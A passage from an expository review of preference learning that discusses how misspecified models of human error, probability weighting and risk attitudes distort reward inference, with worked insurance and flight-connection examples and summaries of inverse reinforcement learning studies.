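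Probability weighting can cause the same error in someone who knows the chances. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, a 5% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 0.11, so the inferred loss would be more than twice as bad as the person considers it. Rawat and Rust note that "model-free" methods, which never estimate transition probabilities, still implicitly assume that people's beliefs are accurate.

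When the reward is known, researchers can sometimes infer a person's beliefs from behavior instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that treated winning the game as the server's known reward and inferred the players' beliefs about their serves. For a traveler, both the goal and the beliefs are usually unknown, and behavior alone isn't always enough to tell them apart.

### How much damage does a small error do?

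Skalse and Abate's 2023 results don't distinguish a slightly wrong reward function from a terrible one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much the error in the inferred reward depends on the error in the human model. They measured the human model's error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model predicts the person's choice probabilities exactly and grows as its predictions get worse.

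They first show that when actions vary continuously, as in steering, then for any model and any set of observed actions they can construct a person who fits the model almost perfectly but whose reward function the learner gets badly wrong. The construction is contrived, though, because it changes the person's behavior at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data.

Their second result excludes such cases. Let $\theta$ be the numbers that define the reward function. If the choice probabilities change smoothly enough with $\theta$, then

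$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where $D$ is the average divergence between the person and the model, and $c$ measures how sharply the probabilities respond to $\theta$. Halving the model's error then halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. Roughly, the condition requires that making chocolate more rewarding never leads a person who prefers chocolate to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy it, but also give a simple navigation problem that doesn't.

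One of their experiments comes close to testing misjudged risk. A simulated person crossed a grid that contained lava, a distant goal of unknown value and a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time, but the person thought this happened less often and so headed for the goal when the waypoint was safer. A learner that assumes the person's beliefs are accurate must overestimate the goal's value to account for this choice. The error in the inferred value grew with the error in the learner's model of the person, but less than proportionally.

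Hong and colleagues also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching pads off to the side. The learner's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved as the researchers shifted its model of the player from a near-perfect pilot toward one that played as these people did.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. They measure the distance between reward functions by how differently the functions rank policies, and find that even mild errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They criticize Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and for leaving open how often the smoothness condition holds.

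The two sets of results are compatible because Skalse and Abate consider the worst case over all reward functions, while each of Hong and colleagues' experiments had a single unknown number. Hong and colleagues' own formula for impatience also allows large errors. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.98 for the person and 0.99 for the model, it only guarantees a divergence below 200, whereas a model that predicted every choice by tossing a coin would never have a divergence above 0.69.

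The reassuring result is less relevant to risk attitudes because the error in the human model often isn't small. In the ten-choice example, the learner with a sensitivity of 0.2 has a divergence of 2.1 from a person who always takes the $40, three times that of a model that predicts each choice by coin toss.

### People who overlook things or are still learning

A wrong sensitivity is harmless only if it is wrong by the same factor everywhere. Enke and Graeber's repeated questions showed that people are much noisier about some lotteries than others, and Xing's paper on limited attention explains how uneven noise can mislead a learner. In Xing's model, the log-odds of preferring one option are

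$$\ell=\eta+b\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the person would see after careful thought, $b$ is how much attention the comparison gets, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a habit of picking the first option. People may split evenly between two options because the options are equally good, or because the difference is hard to notice. The standard model reads both cases as a small difference in reward. If a booking page buries the chance of a missed connection in the details, a learner could infer that travelers barely care about it.

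Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most answers to every question are right. Suppose itinerary A is better than B, and B is better than C. B and C differ only in connection time, which is easy to see, but A differs from both in many small ways. People choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 55% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. If each pair comes up 100 times, A wins 110 comparisons and B wins 118. When all pairs are compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their total wins, so it puts B first.

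Collecting more answers wouldn't change this ranking. Xing shows that even where attention is uniform, halving it roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to tell which option is better.

Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models' answers, contain more circular preferences than chance would produce, and no single score per model can represent them. This fits Xing's account, but it could also happen because people value different things in different comparisons. In a separate dataset of perceptual judgments, sensitivity varied sixfold between people.

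*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) handles inattention by giving each feature of a task its own sensitivity. If a person seems to have ignored a feature during a demonstration, the learner gives that demonstration little weight as evidence about the feature and relies more on extra demonstrations that target it. Similarly, an assistant could ask a traveler directly about connection risk before concluding that they don't mind it.

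People may also not yet know what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers. A traveler new to an airport might book long layovers until they find out how quickly they can change planes there. A learner that treats the early bookings as settled preferences would overestimate the traveler's caution.

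The way a person learns affects what an observer can recover about their rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the observer knows only that the person's average shortfall from the best option shrinks to zero, the observer can identify the best option but generally can't learn anything about how the others compare. Someone who always takes the first option may like it far more than the rest or may value all the options equally. If the person is Boltzmann rational and their estimates of the rewards become accurate over time, the observer can recover the differences in reward from how often the person takes each option. For example, if they take one option twice as often as another, the difference is $\ln 2/\beta$. The observer must know $\beta$, and the person must have tried every option at least once.

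So a learner that relies on the softmax needs people to be somewhat inconsistent. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* excludes people who never vary, because the noise makes the size of a preference visible. The person who took the sure $40 ten times never varied. Under constant relative risk aversion, any $r$ above about 0.24 explains those choices, and ten more of the same wouldn't narrow the range, though offering $30 instead might.

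## Can observed behavior alone separate a preference from a mistake?

Observed behavior alone can't separate a preference from a mistake, because any behavior fits many combinations of what a person wants and how they go wrong. An observer has to assume something about people's mistakes to infer what they want from their choices. A modest assumption may be enough, but without one, collecting more data doesn't help.

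### One purchase, four explanations

Suppose a woman pays $60 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $3,000, which is twice the $30 the insurance pays out on average. At least four explanations fit her choice.

The loss may be as bad for her as losing $6,000, perhaps because a sudden $3,000 bill would force her to borrow at high interest. She may believe that the chance of the loss is at least 2%. Her utility may curve so sharply that one large loss hurts far more than many small ones. Or she may know the chance but weight 1% as if it were about 4%, as the weighting function does with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters. In that case, she would pay up to about $119.

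Most studies of choices like hers use expected utility theory, which allows for only two of these differences between people. They can differ in the curvature of their utility functions or in their beliefs, as Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues note in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*.

The curvature explanation has consequences she would probably reject. Take exponential utility, $u(x)=-e^{-ax}$, where $x$ is the change in her wealth and a larger $a$ means more risk aversion. She buys the insurance if

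$$e^{60a}\le 0.99+0.01\,e^{3000a}$$

The smallest positive $a$ that satisfies this is about 0.000426 per dollar. Now offer her an even chance of losing $L$ or winning $G$. She accepts only if

$$\tfrac12 e^{aL}+\tfrac12 e^{-aG}\le 1$$

The second term is always positive, so $e^{aL}$ must be less than 2 and $L$ less than $\ln 2/a$, or about $1,630. She would refuse any even-odds bet that risked more than this, even if the prize were a billion dollars.

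Economists know this problem from Matthew Rabin, who proved in 2000 that under expected utility, slight caution about small bets implies absurd caution about large ones. If someone would turn down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, however rich she was, then gaining $110 must add no more utility than losing $100 takes away. The dollars she could win are therefore worth at most 10/11 as much to her, on average, as the dollars she could lose. If the utility of an extra dollar never rises as she gets richer, it must fall by at least an eleventh every time she gains another $210. These declines compound, so if she were $21,000 richer, an extra dollar would add less than a ten-thousandth of the utility it adds now. Rabin showed that she would refuse any even-odds bet that risked $1,000, however much she could win.

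There are ways to avoid this problem, but each has drawbacks. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, describes a reply by Cox and Sadiraj, who say that the problem arises if utility depends on total wealth but not if it depends on income. A utility curve over income can bend sharply near zero and straighten out further on. Giving up expected utility doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar arguments apply to other theories. Rabin suspected that loss aversion explains caution about small bets, but it wouldn't explain this insurance if the buyer also counts the premium as a loss, because $\lambda$ then cancels.

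We can't determine from the purchase alone which explanation is right, and an assistant should act differently depending on which one is. The table uses the smallest values that fit for the first three explanations and the 4% weight for the last. We assume that she knows the chances in the second and third decisions.

| Explanation | Renew at $60 after learning that the chance is 1%? | Pay $1,700 to avoid a 50% chance of losing $3,000? | Take an even chance of winning $10,000 or losing $2,000? |
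|---|---|---|---|
| The loss counts double | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She thinks the chance is 2% | No | No | Yes |
| Her utility curves sharply | Yes | Yes | No |
| She overweights small chances | Yes | No | Yes |

(The last row assumes that the assistant goes along with her weighting, which it may have reason not to do.)

### Any goal fits any behavior

No two rows of the table are the same, so three more decisions could tell these explanations apart. But the right explanation may not be among the four. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn without a list of possible explanations.

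They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is the rule, with all its biases, that turns the reward function into behavior. If the person's policy is $\pi$, then a pair fits the person whenever

$$p(R)=\pi$$

According to the theorem, for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. For example, the insurance buyer might want to lose as much money as possible and have a planner that makes her buy insurance anyway.

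Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The observer still can't tell which of the person's choices are mistakes, so more data on her behavior wouldn't help.

An assistant also can't guarantee low regret by acting cautiously. Its regret is the difference between the best result it could have achieved for her and the result it does achieve. If her reward function could be either $R$ or $-R$, then whatever the assistant does, its regrets in the two cases add up to the gap between the best and worst possible results under $R$. At least one of the regrets is therefore at least half that gap.

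Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits can generate the person's policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But it takes only a few extra lines of code to turn the policy into one of three absurd pairs:

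| Reward function | Planner | What an assistant would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Follows the policy regardless of reward | She wants nothing, so any action will do |
| 1 for doing what the policy does, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Everything she does is exactly right |
| −1 for doing what the policy does, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Everything she does is wrong |

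These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible pair also gives a second pair that produces the same behavior. The second pair's program is longer by little more than two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also requires the sensible pair to be more complex than the absurd ones, which they only conjecture. They point out that a sensible pair must include the strength of each bias in each setting. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

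That argument is incomplete. A sensible pair may be complex, but human behavior is complex too, and the shortest program that generates someone's behavior might work from her real goals and biases. In that case, the sensible pair would be as simple as any other. It would still be only a few symbols shorter than its reversed version, which is a very small difference when the result depends on the programming language. So the theorem still holds, but the claim that simplicity favors the absurd pairs is less certain.

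Reversed goals can also be plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that only four tens would beat, and Bob has been betting as if he had them. Alice calls. She may want his money and think four tens unlikely, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we might see whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, but we would first have to know what each part of the procedure meant.

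Preferences may still be knowable despite the theorem. People judge one another's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behavior alone, which the paper calls normative assumptions. A machine would need some too. Human judgment is an obvious but inconsistent source. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

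### Listing the possible mistakes

One way to supply the assumption is to model the mistakes people are known to make and infer from the data which ones a person is making. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for temptation, in which a reward seems much more valuable when it is close. Their program takes many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases and calculates how probable each one is given what the person did.

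In one example, a person goes out to eat three times. Twice he ends up at a donut store, and once he takes a long detour around it to reach a vegetarian cafe. A learner without a model of temptation infers that he prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise. The program of Evans and colleagues instead gives a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the cafe, because someone who expects to give in to temptation has a reason to avoid passing the donut store. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought he preferred the cafe. In a sample that small, 54% is hardly different from an even split, so the result supports the program only weakly.

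The same method works on the insurance buyer. We give each of the four explanations a starting probability of 25% and assume that in each decision she does what the right explanation predicts 90% of the time. She renews after learning the true chance, declines to pay the $1,700 and takes the bet. These choices raise the probability that she overweights small chances to 81%. The first two explanations fall to 9% each, and sharp curvature falls to 1%.

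The result depends on which explanations are on the list. A fifth could be that she wants to lose money but has a reversed planner that makes her act exactly like someone who overweights small chances. If this explanation starts out as likely as the others, it and the overweighting explanation each finish at about 45%, and no further choice could separate them. Only a low starting probability can keep the fifth explanation unlikely, and that probability has to come from something other than her choices. Psychology can suggest which explanations to list. Evans and colleagues checked their program against human judgment, but they said finding alternatives to that standard was a priority for further work.

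A good list of biases may be worth the effort. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of bias and found that biased people can reveal more about their goals than perfectly rational ones, if the learner knows the bias. In their example of merging into traffic, a rational driver merges the same way whether or not she cares about speed, so watching her doesn't reveal whether she does. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed swings off the road to overtake, while one who cares less merges normally.

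In small random worlds, seven of the eight biases were more informative than rationality at some strength. The exception was the one modeled on prospect theory, which compresses gains and losses and weights losses differently. That is discouraging for learning risk preferences this way, but the exception is narrow because the model left out probability weighting. The most informative bias was a form of optimism, which, like probability weighting, distorts how people see chances.

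The benefit disappears if the learner assumes the wrong bias. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated biased people as Boltzmann rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its original guess. When it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, it still did better in many cases than with the Boltzmann model. So a list of biases may not need exact numbers, which nobody has for a particular user. However, all these results come from simulated people whose biases the researchers chose.

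For the insurance buyer, the strength does matter. If she weights a 1% chance as 1%, paying $60 implies that avoiding the loss is worth at least $6,000 to her. If she weights it as 4%, the same payment implies only about $1,500.

### Learning the mistakes from data

Any list of biases will leave something out, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner, meaning the way a person turns goals into actions. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving through small mazes with rewards and penalties, where a move could slip sideways. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and some misjudged the chance of slipping. A neural network learned each person's planner, then used it to infer their goals from their moves.

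The theorem still applies, so Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. They assumed throughout that a person plans the same way in similar mazes, and they tried two further assumptions separately. In one version, they gave the learner the person's goals in 7,000 of the 8,000 mazes. In the other, they gave it no goals but started it with a model of a perfect planner, which it then adjusted. The table shows how much of the possible reward someone would earn by pursuing the goals that each learner inferred.

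| What the learner did | Share of possible reward, average |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choices | 67% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 80% |
| Learned the planner, with most goals known | 90% |
| Learned the planner, starting from a perfect one | 86% |
| Learned the planner with neither kind of help | 3% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. For a simulated person who made no mistakes, the learner without help predicted 72% of moves in new mazes, compared with 64% for the learner that started from a perfect planner, but the goals it inferred were almost worthless. A developer who judged an assistant by how well it predicts a user's bookings could similarly fail to notice that it had inferred the wrong preferences.

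Shah and colleagues were cautious about the successes. When they replaced the neural network with an exact calculation, the share of reward for a person who made no mistakes rose from about 87% to 98%, and they concluded that the network's imprecision lost more reward than learning the biases gained. Their figures are slightly more favorable to learning than that conclusion, because the exact calculation obtained only 9% of the reward when the person was Boltzmann rational, and 72% on average over all 12 kinds of people.

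The people who misjudged the chance of slipping most resemble someone who misjudges a financial risk. For them, learning the planner worked about as well as the better of the two standard assumptions, with the advantage that the developer doesn't need to know which one is better.

To use the first version, an assistant would need tasks where it knows what the user wants. Oprea's riskless "mirrors" might serve, since anyone who wants money should value a mirror at its average payment. Following Rabin's argument, the assistant could also use tiny bets. If nobody has a good reason to be cautious about two dollars, then caution in these bets must be a bias, and the assistant can measure it. But that is also a normative assumption, and a user could reject it. In either case, the assistant would have to assume that the user makes the same mistakes with flights as with small sums of money. Shah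 and colleagues call their own version of this assumption very strong, and different measures of risk preference agree only weakly, so there is little reason to rely on it.

### Which decisions reveal the most?

Even with good assumptions, some decisions reveal nothing about a person's preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) compares two decisions about quarantine. If a perfectly accurate test shows that a traveler is healthy, nobody would quarantine the traveler, however they weigh freedom against public health. If the traveler has some symptoms and no test result, people who weigh these values differently will decide differently.

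The same reasoning applies to a choice between a tight connection and a safer one. Let $q$ be the chance of missing the tight connection. Scale the costs so that a needless layover costs $c$ and a missed flight costs $1-c$. The safe connection is at least as good when

$$(1-q)\,c\le q\,(1-c),\quad\text{which simplifies to } q\ge c$$

A traveler who switches to the safe connection at a 10% chance of missing the tight one therefore considers a missed flight nine times as bad as a needless layover. If she always knew for certain whether the tight connection would work, any $c$ between 0 and 1 would fit her bookings, and Laidlaw and Russell prove that no number of such bookings would narrow that range.

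With uncertain decisions, they prove that an observer can estimate $c$ to within $\epsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$, from

$$m\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how often the person faces chances close to $c$. If the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, about 74 bookings are enough to estimate $c$ to within 5 percentage points with 95% probability. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 30%, 23 are enough. Few travelers book 74 tight or nearly tight connections, so it matters a great deal which ones the assistant sees.

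Laidlaw and Russell allow for some mistakes. A doctor in a busy emergency room might look only at blood pressure and heart rate when deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. An observer who knows this can still work out how the doctor weighs a missed heart attack against needless treatment. Without that knowledge, the observer needs a further technical assumption and usually many more decisions.

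But they also assume that the person maximizes expected utility and that the observer knows the true chances. An airline's records could supply the chances, but if a traveler overweights a small chance of missing a flight, the observer would overestimate how much she minds missing it, as with inverse reinforcement learning.

Her bookings also wouldn't show whether she overweights the chance or mistakenly believes it is higher than it is. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*, show that the two can't be told apart in records of people insuring against a single loss. A laboratory experimenter can rule out the mistaken belief by telling people the chances beforehand, which isn't possible with records of past purchases.

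Observed choices can separate a preference from a mistaken belief when people insure against several losses. Suppose a household has a 5% chance of a car claim and a 5% chance of a home claim. A mistaken belief about either chance stays the same whichever deductibles the household chooses. Under cumulative prospect theory, the weight on a loss depends on its rank. With the 1992 parameters, the larger of the two losses gets a weight of 0.11 and the smaller gets 0.06. Raising the car deductible above the home deductible would nearly double the weight on the car claim, which gives the household a reason to keep the two deductibles equal.

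In simulations of 5,000 households, the correlation between the two deductibles was 0.70 when households weighted probabilities and 0.05 when they misjudged them. Barseghyan and colleagues then fitted the mistaken-belief model to the choices of the households that weighted probabilities, and it couldn't reproduce the pattern. Real households might also choose equal deductibles out of habit, or because an insurance agent suggested it. An observer would have to rule out both explanations before treating equal deductibles as evidence of probability weighting.

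## Can a learning system estimate the risk attitude along with the goal?

A learning system can estimate a person's risk attitude along with their goal, but it must assume what form the attitude takes, and much of the evidence comes from simulated people. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person values an uncertain outcome by its average reward. Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning replaces the average with a formula that can also describe a cautious person, and estimates the formula's parameters from the person's choices. These methods differ mainly in the formula they use and whether they need to be given the person's goal beforehand.

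### Focusing on the worst cases

A risk measure is one way to describe caution. It turns an uncertain cost into a single number. A common example is conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst share $\alpha$ of cases (unrelated to the $\alpha$ in prospect theory). It equals the ordinary average at $\alpha=1$ and approaches the worst possible cost as $\alpha$ shrinks.

Suppose a tight connection gets a traveler home in 8 hours, or in 20 if she misses the second flight, which happens 10% of the time. A safer connection always takes 10 hours. The tight connection is faster on average, at 9.2 hours. But a cautious traveler might look at its worst half of cases, in which she misses the flight one time in five and the average is 10.4 hours. For any $\alpha$ of at least 0.1,

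$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{0.1\times 20+(\alpha-0.1)\times 8}{\alpha}=8+\frac{1.2}{\alpha}$$

This is more than 10 hours if $\alpha$ is below 0.6. Under this model, a traveler who picks the safer connection therefore has an $\alpha$ of at most 0.6.

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, allow for a much larger family, the coherent risk measures. A risk measure $\rho$ is coherent if it meets four conditions for all uncertain costs $Z$ and $Z'$:

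| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| If $Z\le Z'$ in every case, then $\rho(Z)\le\rho(Z')$ | An option that never costs more isn't riskier |
| $\rho(Z+a)=\rho(Z)+a$ | A sure extra cost adds exactly that cost |
| $\rho(\lambda Z)=\lambda\rho(Z)$ for $\lambda\ge 0$ | Doubling every cost doubles the risk |
| $\rho(Z+Z')\le\rho(Z)+\rho(Z')$ | Combining risks never makes them worse |

Every coherent risk measure also has a simple interpretation. The person considers a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible probabilities and uses whichever makes the average cost highest:

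$$\rho(Z)=\max_{q\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_q[Z]$$

With conditional value at risk, the set contains all probabilities up to $1/\alpha$ times the true ones. At $\alpha=0.5$, the traveler evaluates the tight connection as if her chance of missing the flight were 20% instead of 10%. To learn someone's attitude, the learner has to find the set $\mathcal{P}$. In one-step decisions with known costs, each choice rules out some of the probabilities that the set could contain. For longer sequences of decisions, Singh and colleagues look for the set and the costs that make the person's actions most probable, using a softmax to allow for mistakes.

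They tested this on ten people in a driving simulator. Each person tried to stay close behind another car without a collision. Every 1.5 seconds, the car ahead sped up, slowed down or carried on as before (a 30% chance each), or changed lanes (a 10% chance). The researchers described these maneuvers to the drivers but didn't give the probabilities. After a minute of practice, each person drove for a minute to train the learner and for another minute to test its predictions. The learner estimated how much the driver cared about six things, such as staying close and driving smoothly, together with the driver's set $\mathcal{P}$.

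For all ten drivers, it predicted the distance between the cars better than a learner that assumed risk neutrality. Its error was 3% to 22% lower, about 11% on average, and the largest improvements were for the drivers who seemed most averse to risk or to unknown odds. One of them stayed about six car lengths back and drove as if the chance of the other car slowing down were between 50% and 85%.

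For another driver, ignoring risk changed the inferred goal. The risk-neutral learner assigned a weight of 0.23 to the goal of not falling far behind, while the risk-sensitive learner assigned it 0.64 and predicted the distance 13% better. This is some evidence from real people that a learner can mistake an attitude to risk for a different goal.

But the drivers didn't know the odds, so $\mathcal{P}$ mixes their caution with their beliefs. The driver who stayed six car lengths back may have wanted an unusual margin of safety, or may have expected the other car to brake more often than it did. The difference doesn't matter for predicting the driver, but an assistant acting for the driver would need to tell caution from a false belief.

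Coherent risk measures avoid the absurd conclusions that Rabin drew from expected utility. At any scale, someone with $\alpha=0.9$ accepts an even bet only if the gain is more than 1.25 times the loss, so they would refuse an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 but accept one of winning $1,300 or losing $1,000. But multiplying all the stakes by the same amount then never changes a choice, while Holt and Laury's subjects became more cautious as their prizes grew. Conditional value at risk is also never lower than the average cost, so it can't describe someone who buys lottery tickets.

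### Treating surprises as gains and losses

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use prospect theory's value function instead. They build it into Q-learning, an algorithm in which an agent keeps an estimate $Q$ of the total reward from each action and corrects the estimate after each result. Ordinary Q-learning makes a correction proportional to the surprise $y$, which is the difference between the result and the estimate. Their version first passes the surprise through the value function $v$:

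$$Q\leftarrow Q+\eta\,v(y)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. A result that is worse than expected now counts as a loss. A loss-averse agent reacts more strongly to disappointments than to pleasant surprises, and so settles on a lower estimate.

For example, take an even chance of $100 or nothing, and suppose that losses count $\lambda$ times as much as gains and that $v$ is otherwise a straight line. The estimate stops drifting when the two kinds of surprise balance:

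$$\tfrac12(100-Q)=\tfrac12\lambda Q,\quad\text{so } Q=\frac{100}{1+\lambda}$$

The gamble is worth $50 with $\lambda=1$, $40 with $\lambda=1.5$, and about $31 with the 1992 median of 2.25. Under this model, the person who took a sure $40 over this gamble ten times would have a $\lambda$ above 1.5, even though they looked random to a risk-neutral learner.

The learner starts with the reward function and searches for the parameters of $v$ that make the observed actions most probable. Ratliff and Mazumdar tested it on simulated agents crossing a grid with good and bad squares, where 7% of moves went in a direction the agent hadn't chosen. From 1,000 recorded paths, it estimated the agents' choice probabilities to within 5 percentage points on average. In another test, the simulated agent followed prospect theory. The average error was 1.5 percentage points when the learner also assumed prospect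 theory and 5.4 when it assumed an exponential function, whose curve can't bend one way for gains and the other for losses. Even with the exponential function, the learner correctly predicted the agent's most likely path.

They also simulated passengers in Washington, D.C., who had to decide whether to take a ride at the current price or wait for a better one. The prices and travel times came from Uber, but the passengers' attitudes didn't come from real people. The test therefore shows that the method can recover an attitude of the assumed form, but not that real passengers have attitudes of that form.

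### Utility for the total

Under a coherent risk measure, what a person has already won doesn't affect the next choice, because adding the same sure amount to every outcome leaves the options in the same order. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, expect most people to behave differently. They imagine someone partway through a game who can take a sure €50 or gamble on winning €150. That person may prefer the sure €50 if they have won nothing so far, but may be more willing to gamble if they have already won €1,000.

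Their model applies a utility function $U$ to the total reward, instead of to the reward at each step. The person chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[U\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\right)\right]$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. If the gamble pays €150 half the time and $U$ is the square root, the sure €50 has a utility of 7.07 for someone with no winnings and the gamble has 6.12. For someone with €1,000, the sure amount gives 32.40 and the gamble 32.77. So one curve produces caution early in the game and boldness later. Most earlier methods can't represent this, because they assume that a choice depends only on the current state, which usually leaves out the running total.

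To see whether people do this, Lazzati and Metelli gave 15 people from their lab a game with five turns and four levels. On each turn, a player could collect the level's payment, give it up for a one-in-three chance of moving up a level, or collect double with a one-in-five chance of dropping a level. The starting level paid €30 and the top one €500. The participants said what they would do in 33 situations, some of which differed only in how much they had won so far.

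Ten of the 15 gave answers that depended on their winnings. But they didn't actually play, and some of the differences may be noise, since people often change their answers even when a question stays the same. No situation came up twice, so we can't tell how many of the ten would have been this inconsistent anyway.

Lazzati and Metelli also compared four utility functions. For each one, they calculated how far a participant's plan fell short of the best possible plan, assuming that function was the participant's true utility.

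| Utility function | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Square root (risk averse) | 13% |
| Each person's own, from questions about gambles | 22% |
| Straight line (risk neutral) | 28% |
| Square (risk seeking) | 45% |

To estimate each person's own utility function, the researchers named eight sums from €10 to €2,000 and asked what chance of winning €5,000 would be as good as each. These personal functions fitted worse than the square root for 12 of the 15 people. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people can't carry their one-shot preferences over to a game with several turns, and that the square root may happen to suit this game. Another possibility is that people have no single utility function that applies to both tasks, which would fit the weak agreement between other elicitation methods.

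For three participants, the square root, the straight line and the square all had a shortfall of about 1%, so we can't tell from their answers whether they liked or disliked risk. Lazzati and Metelli prove that more data from the same environment can't always solve this problem. Two utility functions can both explain a person's behavior perfectly in one environment, yet lead to entirely different behavior once the probabilities or rewards change. If nothing in the environment is random, every increasing utility function explains the behavior equally well.

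A learner could solve this problem if it saw the person's best policies for every possible set of probabilities and rewards. Only one utility function would then fit, once we fix its values for the lowest and highest totals. If we set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of the top prize at 1, a person who finds a sure amount $x$ exactly as good as a chance $p$ of the top prize must have $U(x)=p$. Varying $p$ until the person is indifferent reveals the utility of one amount, and repeating this for other amounts traces out the whole curve. A real learner sees only a few environments, each of which rules out some curves.

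### Learning both from comparisons

A learner that must know the reward function in advance can be useful in a game that pays money. But an assistant usually doesn't know how much a traveler minds a longer trip or a higher fare, so it has to estimate these preferences along with the risk attitude. Tung and colleagues tried to do this with cumulative prospect theory.

| Method | Risk attitude | What the learner must know | What it estimates |
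|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | A set of probabilities | What the person might care about and what could happen | The weight of each concern, and the set |
| Ratliff and Mazumdar | A value function for surprises | The reward function | The shape of the value function |
| Lazzati and Metelli | A utility function for the total | The reward function | The utility function |
| Tung and colleagues | Cumulative prospect theory | The features and chances of each outcome | The weight of each feature, and the theory's parameters |

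Tung and colleagues simulated a robot moving among pedestrians. The robot had seven possible actions, such as slowing down or turning left. They ran 50 simulations of each action and described every outcome by five features, including progress toward the robot's destination, distance from people and the number of collisions. Simulated users then compared the actions in pairs. Some of these users maximized expected utility. Others followed prospect theory, with either the 1992 parameters or a stronger version that counted losses three times as much as gains and weighted probabilities more extremely.

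Two learners used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the users' preferences from these comparisons. One assumed expected utility and estimated only the weights of the five features. The other estimated the weights and the parameters of prospect theory together. The researchers then measured each learner's regret in new scenes, meaning how much worse its chosen action was than the user's own choice.

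Each learner did best when its model matched the user. With users who followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily as it saw more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's stayed higher. The expected-utility learner had lower regret with users who maximized expected utility, because the prospect-theory learner had to estimate unnecessary parameters.

More data may not fix the simpler learner's errors, as a rough calculation shows. In the stronger version of prospect theory, a 2% chance of a collision gets a weight of about 14%. A learner that assumes expected utility can match this by treating a collision as seven times as bad as the user thinks it is. But the user gives a 50% chance a weight of only about 44%, so in a scene where a collision is that likely, the learner would overestimate how bad the user considers the risk by a factor of about eight.

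Tung and colleagues tested the learners only on simulated users and leave tests with people to future work. The simulated users had exactly the kind of risk attitude that one of the learners assumed, which is unlikely to be true of a real person. Regret measures only whether the robot picks good actions, so low regret doesn't prove that the learner found the right weights. A developer would also have to choose between the two learners without knowing which model fits the user. Testing which one better predicts new choices would help, although a learner can predict well and still infer the wrong goal.

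### Choosing the next question

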